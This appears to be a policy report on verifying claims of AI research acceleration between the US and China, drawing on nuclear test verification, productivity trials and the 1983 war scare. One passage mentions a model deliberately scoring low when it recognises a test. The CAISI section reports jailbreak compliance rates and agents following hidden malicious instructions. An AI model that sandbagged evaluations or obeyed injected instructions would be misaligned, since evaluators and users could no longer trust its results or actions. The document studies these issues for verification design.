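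The sender can therefore support a claim that AI systems now do half of the research steps at a laboratory much more easily than a claim that research there has doubled in speed. For the first claim, it could use interviews, randomly chosen projects and fingerprinted logs, none of which needs new hardware. For the second, it would also need a record of how fast the laboratory worked before, and a rival willing to accept an estimate. Tests that both sides run on the model could add evidence of what it can do, but not of how much the company uses it.

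If the sender then asks its rival to slow down, each side will want proof that the other has stopped, and it will again be hard to prove that something isn't happening. Beijing would want to check for American training runs that Washington said it had cancelled, and a tour of the laboratory where the acceleration began wouldn't help with that.

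## Testing an AI system together

In the late summer of 1988, American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. The two governments had argued for years about whether Moscow was breaking a treaty, and by then they disagreed mostly about how to interpret instrument readings. These joint measurements did a lot to end the argument. Two governments could test an AI system together in much the same way, but the test would check only part of a warning about AI acceleration.

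### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States and the Soviet Union said they would respect the limit, but neither ratified the treaty, and each monitored the other's tests from a distance with seismographs. In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably tested above the limit.

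Analysts estimated a yield from the size of the seismic signal:

magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(yield)

American scientists could work out *a* and *b* for Nevada because they knew the yields of their own bombs. But the rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs seismic waves, while the older, colder rock under the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk lets them through, so the same bomb gives a stronger signal there. If *b* is about 0.75 and *a* is about 0.35 higher at the Soviet site, an analyst who used the Nevada formula would overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and mistake a legal 150-kiloton explosion for one of about 440 kilotons.

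American analysts corrected for the rock but disagreed about how much to correct, and each further 0.1 in magnitude lowers the estimated yield by about 26%. Too small a correction could therefore make the Soviet Union appear to be breaking the limit when it was complying. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

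Washington preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses show how much cable is left at each instant. A larger explosion crushes it faster. The method does not depend on distant rock, but it requires foreigners to work very near a nuclear device, and Moscow preferred seismographs.

The two sides agreed to try both methods. On 17 August 1988 the United States exploded one of its own bombs in Nevada while the Soviet team measured the explosion, and on 14 September the Soviet Union did the same for the Americans near Semipalatinsk. The visitors brought and ran their own equipment, and the host also took its own measurements. The two governments also exchanged the yields of several earlier explosions.

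The methods agreed well for the Soviet explosion. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström (1989) estimated about 113 kilotons from distant seismic records, and measurements at the site gave roughly 115 to 120. In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the treaty, which allowed on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0, and it entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

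The experiment gave both sides a known explosion at the Soviet site, which they could use to interpret years of old seismic records, but it did not directly prove that any earlier Soviet test had been legal. Supporters of a complete test ban were less impressed, and some suspected that the Reagan administration was arguing about measurement to avoid negotiating a ban.

Several of the arrangements would suit an AI test. The visitors used instruments they had built themselves. The 1990 protocol required them to bring two identical sets of equipment, so that the host could choose which set they used and take the other apart to look for spying devices. The protocol also protected the host against cables that might pick up details of the bomb's design.

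The comparison has limits. A yield is one physical quantity, while an AI system can be excellent at one kind of research and useless at another. A company could secretly have human experts do work credited to the AI model, and a nuclear test can't be faked that way. The incentives are also reversed, since Washington feared in 1988 that Moscow was understating the yields of its explosions, whereas a government that warns of AI acceleration wants the measured number to be high.

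### A joint evaluation, step by step

A joint evaluation is a test of an AI system that both governments design, observe and can trust. Allies came close to this in November 2024, when the British and American AI safety institutes published a joint evaluation of a new version of Anthropic's Claude. Commercial rivals did something similar in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models. But none of these parties suspected another of staging the tests.

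Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an American AI system can complete, without help, research projects that take a skilled person a week. The procedure below is original to this analysis, and its numbers are illustrative.

Each government writes 100 research tasks that the other hasn't seen. One task might be to find out why a training run failed, and another to improve an algorithm beyond a figure that the government's researchers reached but never published. Each government also records its own solutions and how long its researchers took to find them. Chinese observers could suspect that the Americans had trained the system on the American tasks, so results for the two sets are reported separately and Beijing can ignore the American set. The Americans could suspect that the Chinese tasks were impossible, but the recorded solutions show that each task has an answer.

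Each side then puts its tasks, solutions and marking rules into a file, adds a long random string so that nobody can guess the contents, and computes the file's digital fingerprint. The two sides exchange only the fingerprints, which would reveal any later change to the files, as they would for the research logs. The Americans also compute and share a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so they can't retrain the model after seeing the tasks without being detected.

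Spies might still have stolen some tasks beforehand. To limit the damage, the two sides randomly draw 20 tasks from each set on the morning of the test. Each side supplies a random number, sealed in advance, and the sum of the two numbers determines the draw, so neither side can control it. If American intelligence had stolen ten of the 100 Chinese tasks, about two of them would be among the 20 drawn.

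The observers also have to know that the model in the room is the one Washington described. The fingerprint proves only that the file hasn't changed since the commitment, so a company could still have built a special model for the test that its own researchers never use. To check for this, observers could pick requests at random from the company's earlier research logs and run them again on the model in the room. The same model should give nearly the same answers under the same settings, though small differences between machines can prevent an exact match. The company could let the observers see how closely the answers match without showing them the text. Monthly fingerprints of the logs would make the logs harder to forge.

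The test runs on servers in a closed room with no outside connection, and both teams stay with the machines. An observer might still suspect hidden human helpers, but the speed of the work is good evidence against this. If 40 tasks would each take a skilled person five days, they amount to 200 days of work. Faking their completion in one day would take about 200 hidden experts, who would also have to get their answers into the sealed room.

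The servers are harder to trust, because one of them could contain stored answers or a concealed radio. Secure chips that could verify their own integrity aren't ready for use between rival major powers. The old rule about two sets of equipment would help, under which the Chinese team would choose one server for the test and take the other away to dismantle. American export controls complicate this, because Washington would be handing over advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. A test on H200s would therefore let Beijing keep the second server without getting anything it couldn't already apply to buy.

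The Americans have their own worry, because the room contains a copy of one of their most valuable files. They would want to bring it in encrypted, allow no storage device out, and destroy the drives in front of both teams at the end.

The two teams may also distrust each other's marking. Chinese markers might fail good answers to avoid conceding the point, and American markers might pass weak ones. Where possible, a program should do the marking, for example by checking whether an algorithm runs faster. For the rest, the organisers can mix the system's answers with answers written by people, so that markers don't know which they are reading. Each team marks all of these answers, and the result includes both scores. The gap between the scores shows how much any disagreement matters.

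Even a fair score is imprecise. If the system solves 24 of the 40 tasks, its measured success rate is 60%, but with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. Because that range includes rates below 50%, a claim that the system succeeds "most of the time" would still be in doubt. Halving the range would take four times as many tasks, or 160.

Only the outputs that the two sides agreed on beforehand leave the room. These might be the number of tasks solved from each set, the time and computing power used, and a statement that nobody intervened. A transcript of the system's work would be more convincing, but it could also teach the receiver how to build something similar. As a compromise, the Chinese team could pick three transcripts and read them in the room. The two sides should also agree to release the score whatever it is, because otherwise the sender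 could run several tests and announce only the best result.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This matters most if the two governments later want to show that a model can't do something dangerous, because the developer or the model itself could deliberately produce a low score. Showing what a model can do is less affected, because it would be hard to fake success on a task the model can't do.

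### Why an impressive model does not prove acceleration

If the system solved every task in the test, Beijing would have very good evidence that the system can do a week's research in a few hours. It still wouldn't know whether American AI research had sped up, because that also depends on how much of the research consists of such tasks.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the standard argument for this in 1967, about computers with many processors. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

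overall speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Two of Anthropic's figures illustrate how much the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. According to the company's index, Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026. Anthropic has also reported a 52-fold speedup in a test where its model had to make a small training program run faster. If AI made 26% of research work 52 times faster and the rest took as long as before, the total time would fall to 0.74 + 0.26/52, or 0.745, of what it was, and research would go about 1.34 times as fast.

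This calculation is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different measures. The 26% is a rating of who leads the work, and doesn't necessarily equal the share of working time that this work used to take. The 52 is how many times faster a program ran after the model had improved it, not how much faster the model did research. The calculation does show that making the model better would hardly help, since even if Claude did its 26% instantly, research would go 1.35 times as fast instead of 1.34.

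| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI does it twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 52 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.34 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.96 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.64 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 14.6 |

*Overall speed of research compared with before, from Amdahl's formula.*

The same excellent model might make research 1.34 times as fast at one company and 4.64 times as fast at another. The observers would need a company's internal records to tell which speedup it was getting.

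The formula also assumes that people do the remaining work one step after another and that the mix of work stays the same. A laboratory with cheap AI labour may run ten experiments where it used to run one, and some of the extra nine may be useful. But staff may spend their time correcting what the AI systems produce, and experiments may have to wait for chips. A sceptic in Beijing could find a reason to lower the 1.34, and an enthusiast in San Francisco could find a reason to raise it, so somebody has to measure the speed of research itself.

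### Timing research with and without AI

The most direct measurement is a randomised trial inside the sender's company, with observers from both sides. Like the trial a Chinese laboratory could run on its own staff, it would compare tasks done with and without AI. Both groups have the extra chips and staff, so these can't explain a difference between them.

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. AI tools were randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

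The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the 19% is weak evidence about the laboratories of late 2026. The gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured is more relevant, because much of the evidence a warning could cite is what staff think about their own work. An inspector who interviewed these sixteen programmers would have heard sincere and consistent accounts that were wrong.

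METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers who had taken part in the first study now took about 18% less time to finish tasks with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR did not trust these numbers, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so METR thought the true speedup was larger than the trial showed. Such trials become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, which is a problem for a government that wants to prove acceleration.

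A trial inside an AI laboratory would need many tasks, because research tasks vary widely in length. Suppose a third of them take more than 2.7 times the typical time or less than 1/2.7 of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of speed, the laboratory would need about 65 tasks. It would need about 365 to detect a 1.34-fold speedup and about 3,450 to detect a 1.1-fold speedup. A large laboratory could complete 365 tasks in a few weeks, but it might need most of a year to detect a small speedup.

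The trial would slow an honest sender's work. If AI reduces the time for a task to 0.745 of what it was, forbidding AI for half of the tasks makes the batch take about 17% longer than it would with AI throughout. As with a pause, the delay would be smaller for a bluffer, so accepting it is useless as a signal, but the result of the trial is informative.

A suspicious observer could doubt the result because everyone in the trial knows which tasks allow AI. A company that wanted to look accelerated could tell its staff to work slowly on the others. Observers could compare the times without AI with the company's records of similar work from before it had good AI tools, and investigate any unexplained slowdown. The company could also pay staff a bonus for finishing tasks quickly, with or without AI. Both governments should contribute to the lottery that decides which tasks allow AI, as they do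 in the draw of the test tasks, so that the company can't reserve easy tasks for AI.

A trial of individual tasks doesn't measure the progress of a whole laboratory. Tasks finished early may wait in a queue for computing power, and people may choose worse problems when solving them becomes easy. Randomising entire projects would capture some of these effects, but few companies have enough similar projects. A task trial combined with a joint evaluation could support the claim that AI speeds up a large part of one company's research by a stated amount, within a stated margin of error, but not a claim about American AI as a whole.

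### The offer to exchange testing practice

Washington and Beijing were not discussing anything this elaborate in late 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording of their September commitments to a dialogue and an incident channel, and neither version mentions testing.

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange testing practice, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, and told the audience to have no illusions about their differences. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that he called for wider cooperation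 in trade, technology and culture and for both sides to manage their disagreements.

Explaining testing methods to each other achieves much less than testing a model together. An American official can describe how his government tests models without showing any results, and the Chinese side can't check whether the Americans really work that way. But such talks could settle questions that a joint evaluation depends on, such as what counts as human help or how to time a task. In the 1980s the Americans and Soviets could at least agree on what a kiloton was, but AI research has no equivalent unit.

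Some Chinese reactions were sceptical. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published two days after the speech, supported dialogue to prevent misuse of AI. But it also said that American limits on high-technology exports contradicted the talk of cooperation, and told Washington not to politicise technical questions. In a friendlier proposal in Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. That subject fits Bessent's offer well, and the two governments could compare release requirements without exposing any model.

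Washington may also want the talks for what it can learn from them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that former American officials saw AI safety talks as a source of insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were presumably trying to persuade American sceptics, but a Chinese official who reads this has a reason to send people who know very little. Khrushchev likewise objected that Eisenhower's flights would gather intelligence. Beijing would find it easier to accept a joint evaluation of an American model, since the technology exposed would be American.

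The later steps did not include a test. UDN reported that the two teams were still working out the agenda and participants for the round on 27 November. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military AI. A joint evaluation would be little use for monitoring it, because a system that waits for human approval in a test might not have to in a war.

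### American tests of Chinese models

The American government already tests Chinese AI systems, but alone. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in the autumn of 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests and found that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost and security.

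When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones.

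Chinese engineers could check much of this, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and anyone can run them. The first finding shouldn't have surprised DeepSeek, whose own paper in *Nature* had reported about two weeks earlier that its models gave many more harmful answers under this kind of attack. The result on party narratives is harder to check, because American testers decided which statements were misleading.

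Washington presented the evaluation as a victory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI, and said relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted. CAISI continued the comparison in later evaluations, and in May 2026 it judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model so far and about eight months behind the American frontier.

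Beijing had responded similarly to earlier measures against DeepSeek. When Australia banned the company's products from government devices in February 2025, China's foreign ministry objected to stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology. The November editorial's complaint about politics is almost identical. A Chinese official who agrees can dismiss even the 94% figure, though Chinese engineers could reproduce it in an afternoon.

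The case is awkward for Bessent's offer. If the two governments exchange testing practice, the American agency with the most to share is CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, the same department that issued the rule against Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. On 20 November, ten days after he made the offer, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported. He may have been right about the cyberattacks, but a Chinese listener could reasonably conclude that Washington uses tests of Chinese models partly to promote American ones.

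These models would still be a good subject for a first joint evaluation. Their weights are public, so nobody would have to hand over a secret, and American results already exist. A Chinese and an American team could run the same 94% test together and compare their results. This would show how far their methods differ on a model both know, though it would reveal nothing about AI acceleration in American laboratories. The 1988 exchange of yields from past nuclear tests similarly helped each side interpret the other's explosions.

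## Misread signals: the war scare of 1983

Pauses, disclosures, inspections and joint tests persuade a rival only if it interprets them roughly as the sender intends, and it can misinterpret them even when nobody lies. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the start of a nuclear war, as it did every autumn, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland armed for a real one. Within months American analysts assessed whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack, and attributed most of the alarm to propaganda. Historians still disagree about which side misread the other.

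### Misperception and deception

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to fit new information to what they already believe about another state. This is sensible up to a point, since a government with good grounds for a belief shouldn't abandon it at the first contrary report. But people seldom ask whether evidence that fits their own view would fit the opposite view just as well. A government that expects hostility will see it in a troop movement, and may also see it in the movement's cancellation.

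A misperception, in this sense, is a false belief that a receiver forms when its expectations shape how it reads a signal. An honest warning can fail in this way, even if the sender gives up something valuable to make it, because a receiver that already has an explanation for an act has no reason to ask what a bluffer would have had to give up to do the same.

In a deception, unlike a misperception, someone sets out to create the false belief. In 1941 Hitler deceived Stalin about the purpose of the German armies in Poland, whereas Stalin misread Churchill largely on his own. Better evidence can expose a deception, but it may do little against a misperception, because the receiver will interpret the new evidence to fit existing beliefs. The sender therefore has to find out what the receiver expects. Jervis observed that senders neglect this because a government that means no harm tends to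 assume that others can see that.

### Operation RYAN

In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services began a programme called RYAN to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had told the Soviet leadership that the agency's main task was to detect an attack in time. He became leader himself in November 1982. In February 1983 Moscow sent some KGB stations abroad a preliminary list of signs to look for. Stations of the GRU, the military intelligence service, also had to report such signs.

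Many of the signs were everyday events. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), found a 1984 East German list that included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, large blood drives, and museums closing to move their collections. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later wrote that stations had to report alarming information even when they doubted it.

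Orders like these produce alarm whether or not there is any danger. Suppose a station notices a sign such as a full car park in 90% of the weeks when a government is preparing for war and 60% of the weeks when it isn't. One report raises an analyst's belief in war preparations from 1% to only 1.5%. If ten stations each report such a sign, and the analyst treats the reports as independent, the belief rises to 37%. But the ten stations may all have noticed the same exercise, or found something because Moscow had told them to look, in which case their reports together are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

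RYAN's influence on Soviet leaders is uncertain. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015, describes a computer model meant to show when the Soviet Union had become so weak that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the model weighed 40,000 factors and by 1984 put Soviet power at 45% of American power. The board thought that Soviet anxiety led to more reports, which in turn increased the anxiety.

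Miles replies that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. The KGB and its allies did not settle the list of 292 signs until 1986. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that nobody had yet taken the central decisions. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, considered RYAN a waste of time. Both accounts could be partly right, because stations could send in alarming reports long before anyone had a working computer to evaluate them.

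### What was new in Able Archer 83

Relations between the superpowers deteriorated throughout 1983. In March Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced his missile defence programme. In June Andropov told the former American ambassador Averell Harriman that war might start through miscalculation. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. In October the United States invaded Grenada after a communist coup. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet officials said could reach Moscow.

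NATO's exercise Able Archer 83 ran from 7 to 11 November, according to a summary by NATO's military headquarters published in *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013). It let headquarters staff practise the change from conventional to nuclear war without moving troops into battle positions. In the script, Orange, a stand-in for the Soviet bloc, had attacked across Europe and used chemical weapons. On 8 November, NATO's commander asked for permission to use nuclear weapons, and he simulated firing them the next day. When Orange kept advancing, he simulated firing more.

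NATO held the exercise every year, but the 1983 version differed in several ways. The National Security Archive (2025) reports that British intelligence later found NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for going nuclear. In earlier years the simulated forces had been at general alert from the start, but this time messages sent before the exercise moved them there step by step from normal readiness. Staff rehearsed a transfer to an alternate war headquarters, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Officers also mistakenly called B-52 flights "strikes" several times, which worried the air force's own reviewers.

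The exercise also concluded Autumn Forge, a months-long series of manoeuvres for which the United States flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. In February 1984 an article in the Soviet General Staff's journal complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for large-scale aggression. The American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told an interviewer that an annual North Korean exercise had once alarmed him in the same way, because if it wasn't an exercise he had already lost five days.

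On 5 November KGB headquarters sent its London station a telegram listing warning signs of an attack, including alerts at military bases, new channels of communication, and consultations between Washington and London. Headquarters assumed that only seven to ten days might pass between the decision to attack and the attack. Able Archer was likely to produce several of these signs. Jones cautions that Gordievsky published the telegram only in English, without the Russian original. Gordievsky also remembered an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November, of which nobody has produced a copy, that reported an alert at American bases and implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

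### Perroots and the Soviet alert

The Soviet military reacted more strongly than it did to earlier exercises. Jones and colleagues, summarising the board's findings, report that it flew more than 36 intelligence flights over northern seas and that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would fire them. They also report that all other Warsaw Pact flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat.

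Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw part of this as it happened and described it in *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989), a letter reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. On 5 November he read an intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three days earlier. One squadron in each regiment had orders to arm its aircraft and be ready to take off within 30 minutes. In another intercept, a squadron asked to leave off its jamming pods because of a weight problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that it was loading real weapons, in a combination it had never carried before.

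His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether American forces should go on alert too. Perroots advised watching carefully but said the evidence did not justify an alert. If American crews had started loading weapons onto aircraft, Soviet observers would have had much better reason to think the exercise was a cover for an attack.

Perroots showed restraint partly because he lacked information. A report that a Soviet air army's alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons" came out only on 2 December, and he wrote that he was uncertain what advice he would have given had he known this earlier. The board concluded that the officers had "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance". The CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots* called the Soviet alert a worrisome episode and accepted that another officer in Perroots's place might have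 recommended a precautionary alert with serious consequences.

### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

The board judged that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It had read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It also had Gordievsky's reports and intercepted Soviet communications, many of which are still secret. But it had little testimony from Soviet leaders, and it recommended that the government interview Soviet and East European officials about the scare.

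Miles worked from East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet files and interviews with former Soviet officers. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence devoted little more than a page to Able Archer. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order. They could therefore check NATO's intentions without relying on NATO's word.

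The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met on 15 and 24 November and discussed mainly domestic business. It had held an emergency session the day after the Korean airliner was shot down. Andropov was seriously ill that autumn, but his bodyguards recalled no advisers gathering at his bedside in place of a formal session. Miles also points to 26 September, when Soviet satellites mistakenly reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement immediately, which would have been harder for commanders who expected an attack.

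The historian Vojtech Mastny wrote in 2009 that nobody had found a high-ranking Soviet official in a position to know who remembered any alarm over the exercise. Jones objects that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then the second most senior officer of the General Staff, called Autumn Forge and its troop airlift "the most dangerous" exercises. But Akhromeyev also said he did not remember Able Archer and had felt no immediate threat of war. He thought then that the United States might one day start a war, which is a weaker claim than that the exercise caused alarm.

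Witnesses on both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Akhromeyev accused Gordievsky of inventing stories to improve his standing in the West, but retired Soviet generals had reasons to deny that a staff exercise had frightened them. The dates are also in doubt. Miles argues that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, just when the exercise script turned nuclear, which would be odd if it feared a real strike. But by the board's account, the halt to flying lasted until the 10th.

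Much of the evidence that could settle the matter is unavailable. The KGB's archives have never been generally open to researchers, and Akhromeyev's journal is not available either. The British government has kept its main intelligence study of the episode secret. In 2025, after the courts upheld the CIA's refusal to release Perroots's original letter, the State Department deleted the letter and the material around it, fifteen pages in all, from its official history. The deleted pages included the department's verdict that the cause of the Soviet response "remains unclear".

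Present evidence favors the board's account of the air force and Miles's account of the Politburo. Parts of the Soviet military took unusual and dangerous precautions, but nobody has shown that the top leaders expected an attack that week. The two accounts also agree that Soviet leaders had a longer-term fear. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the White House staff, wrote that they were not very worried about an immediate confrontation but were very nervous about a decisive shift in military power within five to ten years.

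### When fear is also useful

Soviet leaders were meanwhile telling the world that war was close, and American analysts had to decide whether they meant it. In December 1983 the CIA concluded that Moscow was playing up the danger of war to stop the new missiles, divide NATO and push Reagan into concessions. American agencies jointly stated in two Special National Intelligence Estimates, from May and August 1984, that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The National Security Archive (2013) published these documents.

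The board objected more to the analysts' reasoning than to their conclusion. The analysts had found a separate purpose that was enough to explain each Soviet military step. They had also argued that Moscow could not have expected an attack because it put only selected air units on alert. But they never said what precautions they would have expected a frightened Soviet Union to take, so it is hard to see what could have changed their minds.

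Analysts who explain away each piece of evidence separately make the opposite mistake from the one RYAN encouraged. Suppose each of five military steps is twice as likely if Soviet leaders are afraid than if they are not. If the steps are independent, together they should raise an analyst's estimate of the probability that the leaders are afraid from 10% to 78%. An analyst who finds an innocent explanation for each step and then forgets the step will stay at 10%. The right estimate was probably between the two, since a long-planned military build-up could have caused several of the steps at once.

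In a memorandum to Reagan in June 1984, the CIA's director, William Casey, argued that Soviet expressions of concern had "a dimension of genuineness" because the recent Soviet military steps had placed heavy burdens on the Soviet Union itself. A blusterer, he argued, tries to burden his opponent while bearing little himself. Among other things, the army had stopped helping with the harvest, a step it had last taken before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The next day two senior officials who had taken leading roles in writing the May estimate suggested that he tell his colleagues he had not meant to imply any immediate danger.

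Casey's test could show whether Soviet preparations were serious or bluster, but not whether fear or aggression motivated them. A Soviet Union that planned to attack would have made the same sacrifices, and Casey himself described the steps as signs of increasing aggressiveness.

American officials discounted even an ally's warning. When the British ambassador, Oliver Wright, raised the Soviet reaction with the State Department, its intelligence bureau prepared a sceptical account meant to discourage the British. Some Americans suspected the British of using the scare to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missiles. The State Department later removed every reference to Able Archer from the version of the May estimate it gave NATO allies, though British concern about the exercise had prompted the estimate.

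Reagan's own view is hard to determine. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, recalled in 1988 that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid, which Washington couldn't let bother it, or faking fear, which Washington should be even readier to ignore. By that reasoning, no expression of fear could have affected American policy. But on 18 November 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended one. In June 1984 he wrote that they might be scared of the United States, and that he would like to explore this with their leader face to face.

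The board proposed that analysts estimate how likely each explanation is and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it.

| Explanation of the Soviet alarm | Chance that it is right | Harm if Washington wrongly rejects it | Chance × harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propaganda against the new missiles | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| A power struggle, or an excuse for a poor economy | 25% | 4 | 1.0 |
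| Genuine fear of an attack | 15% | 100 | 15 |

*The three explanations are the board's. The figures are illustrative.*

The least likely explanation deserves the most attention here. Washington could have acted on it in 1984 with little sacrifice, by telling Moscow about exercises in advance and instructing its officers in Europe not to match a Soviet alert. The method is less safe when the precaution requires a large sacrifice. A government that wanted its rival to stop AI research could describe a catastrophe so large that even a tiny chance of it would outweigh everything else in the table.

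If Miles is right, the 1984 estimates were closer to the truth than the board believed. The analysts would still have reasoned badly wherever they treated the usefulness of Soviet alarm as a sign that it was fake. Stalin had made the same mistake with Churchill's message, and Chinese officials risk making it if they dismiss American alarm about AI because it supports chip controls. In a later report, the CIA was more careful and admitted that it did not know how much of the scare was real fear and how much came from officials pursuing their own ends.

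### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

A signal can also fail because it never reaches the people who need it. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had informed Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews of the Russian early-warning radar that picked up the launch. The rocket was larger than those the scientists had used there before, and on radar it resembled a missile launched from an American submarine.

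The crews raised the alarm, and officers activated the briefcase from which a Russian president can authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes they could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down in the Arctic. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching, since the two countries had no quarrel that would have made an attack plausible.

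Norway's notice was true, specific and early, so the failure happened entirely on the receiving side. Such a failure is likely when a notice must pass through many offices, even if each one is fairly reliable. If five offices each forward a notice 90% of the time, it gets through all five only 59% of the time. The sender can't change how another government passes on messages, but it can ask for an acknowledgement from the people who will see the event, in this case the radar crews.

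### How an AI warning could go wrong

If Beijing suspected a secret American breakthrough, it might order its embassies and companies to report signs of one. They would find plenty, such as new power contracts, fewer published papers and researchers who had stopped attending conferences. After a year of such reports, Chinese leaders might take an American warning as a belated admission of something much worse. The risk would be smaller if staff had to state in each report how often the same sign appears in an ordinary month and whether they believed the report. Beijing should also not punish staff for raising an alarm. When the Chinese diplomat Ding sent a warning about Ukraine from Kyiv, his superiors shelved it.

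The sender's ordinary conduct can also contradict its warning. After telling Beijing that AI research had begun to speed up, an American government might move models to guarded sites, stop some publications and help companies buy more chips. A government might do all this whether it was frightened or starting a secret race. Companies might have planned some of these steps a year earlier, just as NATO had scheduled Able Archer in advance.

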